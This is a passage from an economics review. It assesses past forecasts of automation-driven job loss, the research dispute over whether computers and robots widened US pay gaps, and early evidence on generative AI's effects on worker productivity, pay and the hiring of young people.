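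ITIF's *Oops the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022) likewise reports only a slight link between the scores and job losses. It criticises Frey and Osborne for giving high scores to occupations with little chance of automation, including fashion models, school bus drivers and barbers.

Pay followed a similar pattern. Average wages rose by 26% in the high-scoring occupations, 21% in the moderate ones and 22% in the low-scoring ones. Consumer prices rose by about 23% over the same five years, so after inflation, pay changed little in any group. People who work as models also distort these figures, because their pay more than doubled.

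More recent exposure scores would have been a worse guide to job losses in the years before generative AI. Albanesi, Dias da Silva and colleagues (2023), in *Reports of AI ending human labour may be greatly exaggerated*, found that the European occupations most exposed to AI increased their share of employment during the 2010s. In *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025), which uses surveys of British workers, the occupations ranked most exposed in 2017 tended to grow fastest over the next six or seven years, with a correlation of 0.55. Most of this growth came before AI could do much office work, which shows that exposed occupations were growing for other reasons. A forecaster who looked only at exposure would have missed this existing trend.

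The same problem can make a score look better than it is. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) finds that the risk of unemployment in the most exposed American occupations began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's launch, and levelled off afterward. Someone who compared only 2021 with 2023 would have attributed the rise to AI, even though it began without ChatGPT.

### Did anyone do better by following past trends?

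Handel chose 27 occupations that well-known writers on automation had used as examples of vulnerable jobs, from truck drivers and translators to cashiers and lawyers. Between 2008 and 2018, employment in these occupations rose by 7.5%, slightly more than the 6.6% for all jobs. They made up about a fifth of American jobs in both years.

His figures also allow a rough comparison of three ways to predict whether an occupation would grow or shrink over that decade. The data cover all the necessary years for 26 of the occupations. Predicting that every one would shrink would have been correct for 12 of them. The BLS, which publishes ten-year projections for each occupation, was correct for 16. Assuming that each occupation would keep moving in the same direction as in 1999–2009 would have been correct for 19.

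This comparison is a little unfair to the writers on automation, because most of their predictions were for around 2030. Some of the changes were also close to zero, and the figures for the two decades come from slightly different surveys. Still, nothing in the comparison suggests that the list of vulnerable occupations added information beyond past trends.

Handel concludes that the BLS projections performed well for the group as a whole, which was projected to grow by 7.8% and grew by 7.5%. The total was close because large errors cancelled each other out. The BLS expected the number of surgeons to rise by 17%, but that number fell by 30%. It expected a slight fall in the number of labourers who move freight and stock, but that number rose by more than a quarter. It expected a 3% fall in the number of computer programmers, and the actual fall was 41%, although some of that work went abroad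 rather than to machines.

*Reassessing the impact of artificial intelligence on employment* (Handel, 2026), a later study, reached a similar conclusion over a longer period. It compared Frey and Osborne's estimate and the BLS projections with employment from 2010 to 2023. It found strong support for the gradual change the BLS had projected, and little evidence of mass displacement or of a break with earlier trends.

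The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) also evaluates its own projections. Veneri (1997) found that the bureau's projections for 1995 had the right direction for all nine major occupational groups but were too low for six. The BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2014–24 reports that the bureau correctly projected growth or decline 86% of the time, up from 77% in its evaluation for 2012–22. That is only slightly better than predicting growth for every major group, which would have been right 82% of the time because 18 of the 22 groups grew between 2014 and 2024.

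A harder test compares the projections with the assumption that every occupation will keep its existing share of all jobs. For detailed occupations in 2014–24, the BLS's total error was about 7% smaller than the assumption's, and its projection was closer for 475 of 820 occupations. So its economists know something about which jobs will grow, but not much.

The most common mistake in earlier forecasts was to predict too little change. The share of Americans in office and administrative jobs fell by about 2.1 percentage points between 2014 and 2024, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) had projected a fall of only about 0.6 points. Heppner (2025), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market*, finds that BLS projections have historically understated the movement of jobs between occupations by a factor of two to three. For example, the number of data scientists grew by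 553%, when the BLS had projected 23%.

The same tendency may already be affecting current projections. Ten occupations appear in both Handel's study and the data that Broady and colleagues used, so we can compare five years of actual change with the BLS's projections for the full decade.

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's score | BLS projection, 2019–29 | Actual change, 2019–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
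| Telemarketers | 99% | −14% | −51% |
| Counter and rental clerks | 97% | +1% | −3% |
| Forklift and industrial truck operators | 93% | +3% | +28% |
| Maids and housekeepers | 69% | 0% | −8% |
| Reservation and ticket agents | 61% | −3% | +3% |
| Personal financial advisers | 58% | +4% | +29% |
| Customer service representatives | 55% | −2% | −7% |
| Interpreters and translators | 38% | +20% | −9% |
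| Public relations specialists | 18% | +7% | +15% |
| Journalists and news analysts | 7% | −11% | −6% |

The BLS has the direction right for seven of the ten occupations, counting the tiny fall it projected for maids, but most of them have already changed by more in five years than it projected for a decade. The number of translators grew by 49% between 2008 and 2018, while machine translation was improving, and the BLS expected globalisation to keep increasing demand. Instead, employment fell. The figures for 2019–24 leave out self-employed people, who do much of the world's translating, and they don't show what caused the fall. But they are a reason not to assume that an occupation that has survived one generation of machines will survive the next.

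### Where the forecasters went wrong

Errors about capability have gone in both directions. Frey and Osborne gave writers a 4% chance of being automated and editors a 6% chance, because they thought creative work would be hard to automate. Broady and colleagues report that by 2024, people in an experiment had rated jokes by an early version of ChatGPT at least as funny as jokes by other people, and writing and editing were among the occupations where AI was most applicable. Yet the number of writers grew by 4% between 2019 and 2024, and the number of editors fell by only 1%. So Frey and Osborne's forecast for these jobs has been roughly right about employment so far, even though their reason was wrong.

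Fast food is an example of forecasters getting the timing wrong. In 2012 a San Francisco start-up demonstrated a machine that it said could make 350 hamburgers an hour and pay for itself within a year. Some writers concluded that robots could cut fast-food employment by a quarter to a half by about 2030. But the number of fast-food and counter workers rose by almost 30% between 2008 and 2018. There is still time before 2030, but employment would have to fall very quickly for the forecast to come true.

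Radiology is harder to classify. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, thought radiologists' job prospects over the next five to ten years were quite poor. That period has now passed, and Hinton has admitted he was wrong, according to Bolt (2026) in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, an article on a conservative American news site. American Medical Association data show that the number of radiologists who mainly treated patients rose from 36,493 in 2016 to 37,068 in 2019.

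Hinton was nearly right about the technology. According to Handel, numerous studies found that AI could interpret images as well as radiologists or better. But radiologists also do other work, and demand for them depends on how many old people need scans and how much insurers pay for each one. Their share of all doctors fell from about 4.4% in 2016 to 4.3% in 2019. AI might have slowed the occupation's growth without shrinking it, but other causes are just as plausible.

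Many of the forecasters assumed that an occupation consists mainly of the task a machine has just learned to do. When software became good at sorting through legal documents, some writers expected lawyers to suffer. But Handel cites research finding that lawyers spend only about 4% of their billed hours reviewing documents. Robots spread through warehouses in the 2010s, but online shopping grew so fast that warehouses hired more people.

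Forecasters can list existing jobs more easily than they can imagine new ones, so their forecasts tend to be too pessimistic. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed research on AI and jobs and found no academic work that systematically tries to predict new occupations.

### Forecasters who expected too little from AI

By contrast, recent forecasts of AI progress seem to have been mostly too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks it would have worked pretty well to take what those executives expected within six months and allow six to 18 months for it.

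Todd was more optimistic than most, but in August 2025 he predicted that AI would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September 2026. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median respondent didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

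Forecasts of revenue were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Revenue is better evidence about jobs than test scores are, because it shows that people and firms are paying to use AI. But a firm can buy AI to replace its staff, to help them or to do something it never did before, and all three add to revenue.

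Todd's title is a little too sweeping. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a separate set of predictions and found that the median forecast was close on most tests. Forecasters expected AI to score 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and it scored 40.7%. But on a test of computer hacking, they expected 62% and AI scored 82%. The larger errors in Todd's comparison mostly concern 2026, when AI progressed faster than forecasters had expected.

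On jobs, however, Todd agreed with most other forecasters that AI would not have had a large effect on employment or economic output by now, and it hasn't. So forecasters were roughly right about jobs over these 18 months, even though they were wrong about AI's progress. If they had made the earlier mistake of treating every new capability as a lost job, knowing about that progress in advance would have made their employment forecasts worse.

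### What can a reader infer from the two records?

The record of past employment forecasts is a good reason to doubt predictions that infer the number of jobs lost within ten years directly from what AI can do. It gives less reason to expect that jobs will be safe, because every earlier machine left plenty of tasks that people did better, and displaced workers could move into those. If AI comes to do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people, the old forecasts will be a poor guide, because none of them was about such a machine. The tests of Frey and Osborne's scores and of the BLS projections also use employment data that end in 2024 or earlier, when AI was much less capable than it is today.

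Todd's record justifies doubting confident claims that AI won't be able to do a certain kind of work by 2030. It also suggests that adoption may be faster than in the past, given how much customers already pay. But we can't tell from either point how many workers employers will then want, which is what Roessner misjudged.

Both records are also short. The best-known employment forecasts concern one country and mostly one technology, the computer, so they provide few independent tests. People may also remember these forecasts because they were dramatic and have forgotten duller, more accurate ones. Todd's 18 months cover a single period of rapid progress, and he chose which forecasts to score.

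Few forecasters said who would lose and by when, which is the more serious limitation for a dispute about winners and losers. Leontief and Duchin did, as did Roessner, but the White House gave no date. None of them predicted what would happen to the people who left the shrinking occupations. Employment counts don't show what happened to them either, because the number of typists falls by one whether a typist moves to a better-paid job or never works again.

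## Did computers and robots widen pay gaps, and how was that established?

Employment counts can show that a forecast of job losses was wrong, but disputes about pay are harder to settle because economists can agree on what happened to wages and still disagree about why. American college graduates earned 38% more than people who had only finished high school in 1979, and 55% more in 1989. Few economists disputed these figures, but by the early 1990s they had two leading explanations. One was that foreign competition had hurt less educated workers. The other was skill-biased technological change, the idea that new technology, above all the computer, had raised demand for skilled workers relative to everyone else.

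### Krueger's computer premium

Researchers first linked technology to pay gaps indirectly. Graduates' relative pay had risen even though a growing supply of graduates should have lowered it, so researchers inferred that technology had raised demand for them. Krueger (1993), in *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure*, looked for more direct evidence in two government surveys of whether Americans used a computer at work. About 25% did in October 1984 and 37% in October 1989.

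In 1989, computer users earned 38% more per hour than other workers. They were also better educated, so Krueger compared people with the same schooling, experience, sex, race and union membership, which cut the gap to about 21%. Comparing people in the same narrowly defined occupations and industries cut it to 11%. He estimated that using a computer raised pay by 10% to 15%.

He then estimated how much of the widening pay gap computer use could explain. An extra year of schooling raised pay by 7.6% in 1984 and 8.6% in 1989. With computer use held constant, the gain rose only from 6.9% to 7.5%, so computers seemed to account for 37% of the increase. When he let the pay premium for computer use vary with education, the figure was about 50%. By the same method, computers accounted for 127% of the increase for women, which shows that the estimates were imprecise for smaller groups.

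Krueger knew that employers might give computers to their most able workers, who would have earned more anyway. People who used computers only at work earned 18% more than non-users, while people who used them only at home earned 7% more. The two premiums should have been similar if ability explained the difference in pay. Among secretaries, computer users earned 9% more than non-users in 1989. In a separate survey of young high school graduates, the premium stayed at about 11% after he accounted for test scores and grades.

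These checks make it less likely that computer users earned more simply because they were cleverer. They don't rule out that computer users had better jobs for reasons unrelated to computers, and one of Krueger's own results suggests they did. Email had the highest pay premium of any computer task, probably because senior executives used it.

### The pencil test

In 1997 John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke repeated Krueger's comparison with German surveys that also asked about many other tools. German computer users earned a premium similar to the American one, but people who used calculators, telephones, or pens and pencils also earned large premiums, as did people who sat down at work.

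Nearly every German worker could use a pencil, so employers had no reason to pay extra for the skill. Pencil users probably earned more because they tended to have office jobs, which paid better for reasons the usual statistical controls missed. If Krueger's method produced a false effect for pencils, it might also exaggerate the effect of computers. Spitz-Oener writes in *The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited* (2007) that research on the wage effect of computer use "effectively came to a halt" after this result.

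The pencil test was much weaker evidence against the broader claim that computers widened pay gaps. If computers make accountants more valuable, firms will compete to hire them, and pay will rise for all accountants, including the few who never touch a computer. Accountants would then earn no premium for using a computer, but computers would still have widened the pay gap between accountants and cleaners.

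### Did the timing fit?

Economists who blamed technology also had evidence that didn't depend on Krueger's premium. *Computing Inequality* (Autor, Katz and Krueger, 1998) found that most of the growth in demand for graduates came from shifts within industries toward more skilled workers. This counts against trade as the main cause, because if imports had mainly destroyed low-skilled industries, much of the change should have come from workers moving between industries.

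Card and DiNardo (2002), in *Skill Biased Technological Change and Rising Wage Inequality*, attacked the case for technology more broadly. They started from the equation that most researchers used, which in simplified form is:

growth in graduates' relative pay = push from demand − (growth in graduates' relative supply ÷ σ)

Here σ measures how easily employers can replace graduates with high school workers, and a common estimate is 1.5. From 1967 to 1982, the relative supply of graduates grew by 4.5% a year, which lowered their relative pay by about 3% a year. After 1982, supply grew by only 2% a year, which lowered relative pay by about 1.3% a year. Annual growth in graduates' relative pay would therefore have risen by about 1.7 percentage points even if demand had kept growing at the same pace.

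Researchers calculate the effect of demand on relative pay indirectly, as whatever changes in supply don't explain, and then often call it technology. Card and DiNardo pointed out that technological change, defined this way, is present whenever relative pay doesn't fall as supply rises. The estimated effect also depended on the years included. They estimated that demand raised graduates' relative pay by 2.7% a year when they fitted the equation to data for 1967–1990, but by 1.4% a year when they added the years to 1999.

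To test the theory, they compared when pay gaps widened with when computers spread. The gap between workers near the top and bottom of the pay scale (the 90th and 10th percentiles) grew by 17% between 1979 and 1999, but about three-quarters of that growth had happened by 1984, only three years after IBM released its first personal computer. Computer use at work doubled between 1984 and 1997, while overall wage inequality hardly changed after 1988. *Computers and the Wage Structure*, a separate study of Krueger's claim, also found that most of the growth in inequality came too early for computers to be the main cause.

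Card and DiNardo also asked which groups should have pulled apart if computers mostly helped the people who used them.

| Pay gap | What computer use predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Male and female graduates | Wider, because male graduates used computers more | Narrowed, much as it did among high school workers |
| White and black workers | Wider, because white workers used computers more | Roughly stable in the 1980s and 1990s |
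| Female graduates and high school workers, by age | Similar widening at all ages | Widened more among younger women |
| New computer science graduates and humanities graduates | Wider | Narrowed in the 1980s |

Defenders of the computer explanation have two reasonable replies. The first is that computers were spreading before the personal computer, and in 1971 about a third of American workers were already in workplaces with access to a mainframe. This weakens the original case, however, which relied partly on inequality rising soon after the personal computer arrived. The second reply is that computers may have favoured skilled workers less in the 1990s than in the 1980s. But without an independent measure of how strongly a technology favours skill, that explanation could fit any pattern of wages.

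### Minimum wages and unions

Card and DiNardo thought the minimum wage explained much of the early rise in pay gaps. In 1979, the most common wage among women with a high school education was $2.90 an hour, exactly the federal minimum. Over the next five years, prices rose by 48% and the minimum wage by only 15%, so the minimum wage lost about 22% of its purchasing power. In a regression, the real minimum wage alone accounts for more than 90% of the variation in the gap between high and low earners from 1973 to 2000.

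That fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because anything that changed sharply in the early 1980s would correlate with inequality. Unions were also declining then, and the 1982 recession moved many workers out of their old jobs. The economist David Lee's comparison between states is more convincing, because a single federal minimum wage affects more workers in states where wages are low. He concluded that the fall in the minimum wage's real value could explain nearly all of the rise in overall inequality in the 1980s.

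But a low minimum wage can't easily explain why lawyers' pay grew faster than electricians'. In 2008 David Autor, Lawrence Katz and Melissa Kearney measured the top and bottom halves of the pay scale separately. The gap between the middle and the bottom stopped growing in the late 1980s, as the minimum wage explanation predicts, but the gap between the top and the middle kept growing through the 1990s. Overall inequality had seemed stable, which hid this difference. Goldin and Katz (2012), who attribute the growth in demand for skills largely to technology, cite this paper and Card and DiNardo's as contrasting evaluations. The result partly answers the objection about timing, but it doesn't show that computers caused the growth at the top.

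### From skills to routine tasks

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) asked what computers did, where earlier work had asked who used them. They defined a task as routine if a machine could do it by following explicit rules, as in bookkeeping or repetitive assembly work. They predicted that computers would replace people in routine tasks and make them more productive at solving unfamiliar problems, persuading and managing. They expected little direct effect on physical work that is hard to reduce to rules, such as cleaning.

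Their model puts this into one equation:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

Q is output, L_R is routine labour, C is computer capital, L_N is non-routine labour, and β, a number between 0 and 1, sets the importance of non-routine work. The formula adds computers to routine labour, so a firm will not pay a person more for a routine task than a computer would cost. As computers get cheaper, routine pay falls with their price. Firms then use more routine work in total, most of it done by machines, and each hour of non-routine work becomes more valuable.

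To test this, Autor and colleagues combined government descriptions of what each job involves with employment data from 1960 to 1998. They ranked jobs by how much they relied on each kind of task. Between 1970 and 1998, the average job moved down 8.7 percentiles in routine mental work and up 11.5 in work such as managing and negotiating. The changes were largest in industries that adopted computers fastest.

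Those industries might have been changing anyway, so the researchers looked at the 1960s, before computers were common in offices. If an older trend were responsible, the industries that later computerised fastest should already have been losing routine work, but the researchers found no significant relationship in that decade. They also found the shift away from routine work among workers at every education level, which weakens the explanation that employers were just reorganising jobs to suit a better-educated workforce.

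The results depend partly on how one measures tasks. With a different set of measures, the link between computers and routine mental work was significant only in the 1990s, and the link with managing and negotiating already appeared in the 1960s. The headline estimate in a 2001 draft was that changes in tasks accounted for 30% to 40% of the growth in relative demand for graduates, but the final version put it at 60%.

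Still, the theory fits the later wage data better than a simple preference for skill does. Bookkeepers and telephone operators were often in the middle of the pay scale, so replacing them could widen the gap above the middle without widening the gap below it. Schaal cites later work by Autor and David Dorn, which found that demand grew for both high-skill and low-skill jobs and fell for those in between. The theory is less helpful in explaining the racial gap or the difference between younger and older graduates.

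### Why did two studies of robots disagree?

Industrial robots are easier to study than computers because they do a narrower range of work and some industries use far more of them than others. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) compared US local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. They calculated each area's exposure to robots from the number of robots each industry added per worker nationally and the share of local workers in that industry. Suppose carmakers across the country add 10 robots per thousand workers. The car industry then contributes 2 robots per thousand workers to the exposure of a town with 20% of its workers in car plants, and 0.2 to that of a town with 2%.

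This measure excludes a town's own robot purchases, which might depend on how well the local economy was doing. The final version of *Robots and Jobs* estimates that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. The areas most exposed after 1990 had shown no unusual trends before then. Exposure to robots was only weakly correlated with exposure to Chinese and Mexican imports, which makes it easier to separate the effects of automation from those of trade.

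Graetz and Michaels reached a more favourable conclusion in a 2018 study of industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. They estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth and lowered output prices, without significantly reducing total employment. *Robots at Work* (2015), an earlier version of the study, reported that robots also raised wages.

The researchers probably disagree partly because some compared towns and others compared industries. When robots replace workers at a car plant, those workers spend less at local restaurants, which may then lay off waiters. A comparison of towns includes the waiters' losses, but a comparison of industries doesn't attribute them to the car plant's robots. Neither comparison directly gives a national total, because cheaper cars benefit buyers in every town, including towns without robots. Economists need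 a model of trade between places to add such gains.

Stronger unions or employment protection may also lead firms in some of the 17 countries to retrain workers whom an American firm would dismiss. Finding no significant fall in employment doesn't prove that employment didn't fall, since the data may be too noisy to reveal a modest loss. In *Robots at Work?*, Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2021) re-examined the Graetz and Michaels study and warned of pitfalls in industry-level data.

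The two studies agree more on pay gaps than their headline findings suggest. Graetz and Michaels found that robots reduced low-skilled workers' share of employment. Robots can therefore shift work away from the lowest-paid people even when the total number of jobs stays the same.

### How much did automation contribute?

In a 2022 paper, *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality*, Acemoglu and Restrepo tried to measure how automation had affected wages across the American workforce. They divided workers into 500 groups by characteristics such as education, age and sex, and estimated how much routine work each group had done in industries that later automated. Groups that had done more of this work had worse wage growth. They attributed 50% to 70% of the changes in pay gaps between groups since 1980 to this pattern, and found little role for declining unions or rising market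 power.

The evidence for automation is less direct here than in Acemoglu and Restrepo's study of robots. One of their main measures infers automation from a fall in an industry's labour share, which can also fall when firms gain market power or workers lose bargaining power. They tested for these possibilities, but routine factory workers faced automation, imports and weaker unions in the same decades, so separating their effects is hard. The estimate also covers only differences between groups. In Card and DiNardo's data, education, experience and race explained only about 35% of the variation in men's wages in the 1990s, so most of the inequality was among men who were similar in all three.

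Estimates for rival causes can therefore add up to more than 100% without contradicting each other.

| Proposed cause | What researchers were explaining | Share attributed to the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Computer use | Rise in the return to schooling, 1984–89 | A third to a half |
| Lower real minimum wage | Rise in overall wage inequality in the 1980s | Nearly all |
| Computers changing job tasks | Growth in relative demand for graduates, 1970–98 | 60% |
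| Automation of routine work | Changes in pay between groups since 1980 | 50–70% |

The cause in each row explains a different outcome, but the causes may reinforce each other. For example, a machine that reduces demand for low-paid workers will cut their wages further if the minimum wage is too low to stop the fall.

Researchers still use routine work to measure automation in the computer era, but they are more cautious about applying this measure to AI. Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, use it for 2017–2023 and warn that someone who moves to less routine work may become more exposed to AI. Machines can now drive through city traffic and read scrawled handwriting, which Autor and colleagues gave in 2003 as examples of tasks that no one could reduce to rules.

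### Observations that separate the explanations

Everyone in this dispute could see that pay gaps had widened, but this couldn't identify the cause because every explanation had been designed to fit it. More data of the same kind helped little. Even Krueger's pay premium for computer users would be expected whether computers raised pay or well-paid people were just more likely to use them. The pencil question helped because a premium for pencils is likely if office jobs pay more and very unlikely if the premium reflects a scarce skill. The 1960s were useful to Autor and colleagues for the same reason, since a long-standing trend would have appeared in that decade and an effect of computers would not.

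A forecast can also come true without confirming the explanation behind it. Krueger expected the computer premium to fall as schools taught more people to use computers. But if the premium only reflected the better jobs that computer users held, it should also have fallen as computers spread to ordinary jobs. A fall would have made his forecast correct without showing whether computer skills raised pay.

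## What has AI done so far to pay, jobs and wealth?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the evidence on how generative AI affects workers covers less than four years. Economists have since run many experiments, and they have payroll records and surveys through summer 2026. They broadly agree that AI helps weaker workers more than stronger ones on simple tasks. They disagree about whether AI explains why American firms are hiring fewer young people for office jobs, and they know very little about its effect on wealth.

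### Who benefits most from AI assistance?

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages, which let them compare agents who had it with agents who didn't yet. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour, and the less experienced and less skilled resolved about 30% more. Leigh notes that an agent with two months' experience did about as well with AI as one with more than six months' experience did without it. The most skilled agents gained nothing, and the quality of their answers fell slightly, according to *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 overview by the Stanford research institute SIEPR. A likely reason is that the assistant had learned from the company's past conversations, so it gave novices advice that the best agents didn't need.

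Randomised experiments on simple tasks mostly find that AI narrows gaps in performance. On the business problem that Cruces and colleagues set, AI helped less educated people catch up. SIEPR describes an experiment in which programmers with an AI coding tool finished 56% faster, and the less experienced programmers gained most. In another, ChatGPT helped people of all abilities write faster, but it was the weaker writers whose work improved.

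Some of this catching up may be superficial. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn of "passive pasting", in which people hand in the AI's answer unchanged. If two people do this with the same AI, the gap between their work disappears, but neither has become better at the job and their employer has less reason to pay either of them.

An experiment with entrepreneurs in Kenya had the opposite result. Weaker entrepreneurs who received an AI assistant had lower revenues and profits than similar entrepreneurs without one. They tended to follow generic advice that didn't suit their businesses, while stronger entrepreneurs picked out suggestions that did. The benefit of AI depends much more on the user's own judgement in running a small shop than in customer support, because a support agent usually finds out within minutes whether an answer worked, while a shop owner may need months to discover that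 a price cut was a mistake.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that more than 70% of the experiments they reviewed used simple tasks. They counted a task as complex if it scored high on at least three of four features: the knowledge it requires, how unclear its goal is, how much it depends on other tasks, and how much context it needs. On complex tasks, some studies found that weaker workers gained more, while others found that stronger workers did. There is therefore good evidence that AI narrows the gaps between workers who answer support questions, but poor evidence that it does so for people running a business.

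### Why a smaller productivity gap may not narrow pay

Suppose a novice support agent resolves 20 problems a day and a veteran resolves 30. With AI, the novice resolves 26 and the veteran still resolves 30, so the veteran's lead shrinks from 50% to 15%. If the company paid agents per problem resolved, the pay gap would shrink by the same amount.

But most companies pay by the hour or month, and this one could leave wages unchanged and keep the extra output. It could also employ fewer novices. A team of ten novices and ten veterans used to resolve 500 problems a day, and with AI it needs only eight novices to do the same. Or the company could cut the veterans' pay, because novices can now nearly replace them, which would narrow the pay gap without any novice earning more.

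Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, tested whether the gains from AI had raised workers' pay in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 people in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, from accountants to teachers, and linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours. They compared changes in pay between chatbot users and non-users since ChatGPT's release. By December 2024 the average difference was close to zero, and they could rule out effects larger than 2%. They found the same for daily users and people who reported large productivity gains.

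Many of these workers believed that AI saved them time. In workplaces that encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained staff to use them, 19% of workers reported saving more than an hour a day. Most users (85%) said they spent the saved time on other tasks. Most people in these occupations negotiate their pay every year, so they had some opportunity to ask for a raise.

This is the best direct evidence on AI and individual pay. It counts against large early effects in either direction but doesn't rule out small ones. Someone who saves 20 minutes of an eight-hour day gains about 4% of their working time, and if their pay rose by a third of that, the study would probably miss it. Like Krueger's comparison of computer users with other workers, it would also miss any change in pay that users and non-users share.

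Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for Danish chatbot users who moved to a new occupation than for other employed workers. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that chatbots may help people enter occupations in which they lack expertise. But ambitious people may be more likely both to try new software and to change jobs, so AI may not have caused the difference.

### Are firms hiring fewer young people because of AI?

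The best-known evidence that AI is already harming a particular group comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers. They divided occupations into fifths by exposure to AI, using the scores from Eloundou's team. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed fifths fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three grew by about 10%. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. Older workers show no comparable gap.

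On the simpler measure, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. The well-known figure of 13%, from the study's first version in August 2025, isn't comparable with these because it came from a regression that adjusted for changes at each firm.

Firms opened this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of conversations with Claude to compare occupations by how people use AI. Young people's employment fell in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to AI, and was flat or rising in those where people tend to work with it. In their summary of the new version, they treat this as one of the better reasons to suspect that AI is the cause, because higher interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce the same pattern.

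They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the fall, and some of their results give reason to doubt that it did. The table compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with those in the least exposed fifth, after adjusting for other differences between occupations.

| Adjustment | Difference in employment growth since November 2022 |
|---|---|
| None | −18 points |
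| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of graduates | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points, not statistically significant |

Adjusting for the share of graduates halves the estimate, but it isn't clear which estimate is better. If something else hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller estimate is closer to the truth. If AI mainly replaces knowledge that people learn at university, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. These possibilities are hard to separate because graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any of the least exposed occupations. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap among jobs that few graduates do, so problems with education are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

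ADP's clients also may not represent the country, since they tend to be larger firms. In the ADP data, young people's employment grew 13 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In a large national survey by the Census Bureau, the difference was only 2 points and could have been zero. The Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey in 2024, which may explain some of the discrepancy. The two sources closely match for professional, information and financial services. It therefore seems safe to say that young people's employment fell behind in exposed office jobs, but not that the gap is 19% across the whole country.

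Dividing occupations into fifths requires only ranking them by exposure, so the disagreement Lund and colleagues cite about the level of exposure matters little here. Five other exposure measures gave similar results.

### Remote work, interest rates and timing

The economist David Deming thinks timing is the simplest objection to blaming AI for the relative decline in junior hiring. In *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, published in his newsletter Forked Lightning, he points out that the decline began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT was released. The Federal Reserve started raising interest rates that March, and many technology firms had overhired during the pandemic.

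Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, blame the fall in the junior share of new hires on remote work, which makes new staff harder to train and supervise. They used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. When they analysed AI and remote work separately, the junior share of new hires in an occupation much more exposed to AI than another (by two standard deviations) fell by about 5 percentage points by 2025, and remote work predicted a fall of the same size. When they analysed the two together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply, often to nearly zero.

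Brynjolfsson and colleagues then followed this method as closely as they could with the ADP data, and AI exposure still predicted a fall. They think the two teams disagree because their data differ. Lambert and Schindler use online professional profiles and classify hires by the seniority of the job, while the ADP records include each worker's age.

Both teams have trouble separating the effects of AI from those of remote work, because the jobs people can do from home are mostly the jobs AI can help with. Researchers have to rely on the exceptions. Family therapists can work remotely but have relatively low exposure to AI, while bank tellers, receptionists and file clerks are exposed but have to work on site. These exceptions have problems too. For example, the number of file clerks was already falling long before ChatGPT, so a further fall is weak evidence of AI's effect.

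Deming thinks remote work prepared the way for AI by turning junior employees' tasks into digital files that a machine could process. If he is right, it may be a mistake to ask which of the two is responsible, and adjusting for remote work hides some of AI's effect.

Interest rates are a weaker explanation. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen argued in a February 2026 reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, that higher rates affect employment in general but don't explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more than the rest. The gap has also kept widening since interest rates peaked. SIEPR notes that once Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for some rival causes, the fall became noticeable only in 2024, when AI was more capable and more firms used it. Most plausibly, something other than AI started the decline in 2022 and AI has contributed since about 2024, but nobody has shown how much.

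### Exposed occupations and firms that adopt AI

If AI caused the decline, firms that use it should have cut employment most. Humlum and Vestergaard found that young people's employment in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but that workplaces that encouraged chatbot use didn't reduce it more than others. They ruled out even modest differences in hiring, departures and total pay. American evidence is similar. SIEPR cites a Federal Reserve study that found no sign that firms advertised fewer jobs because they adopted AI, and another in which firms that bought AI services increased employment by 10% over the next two years.

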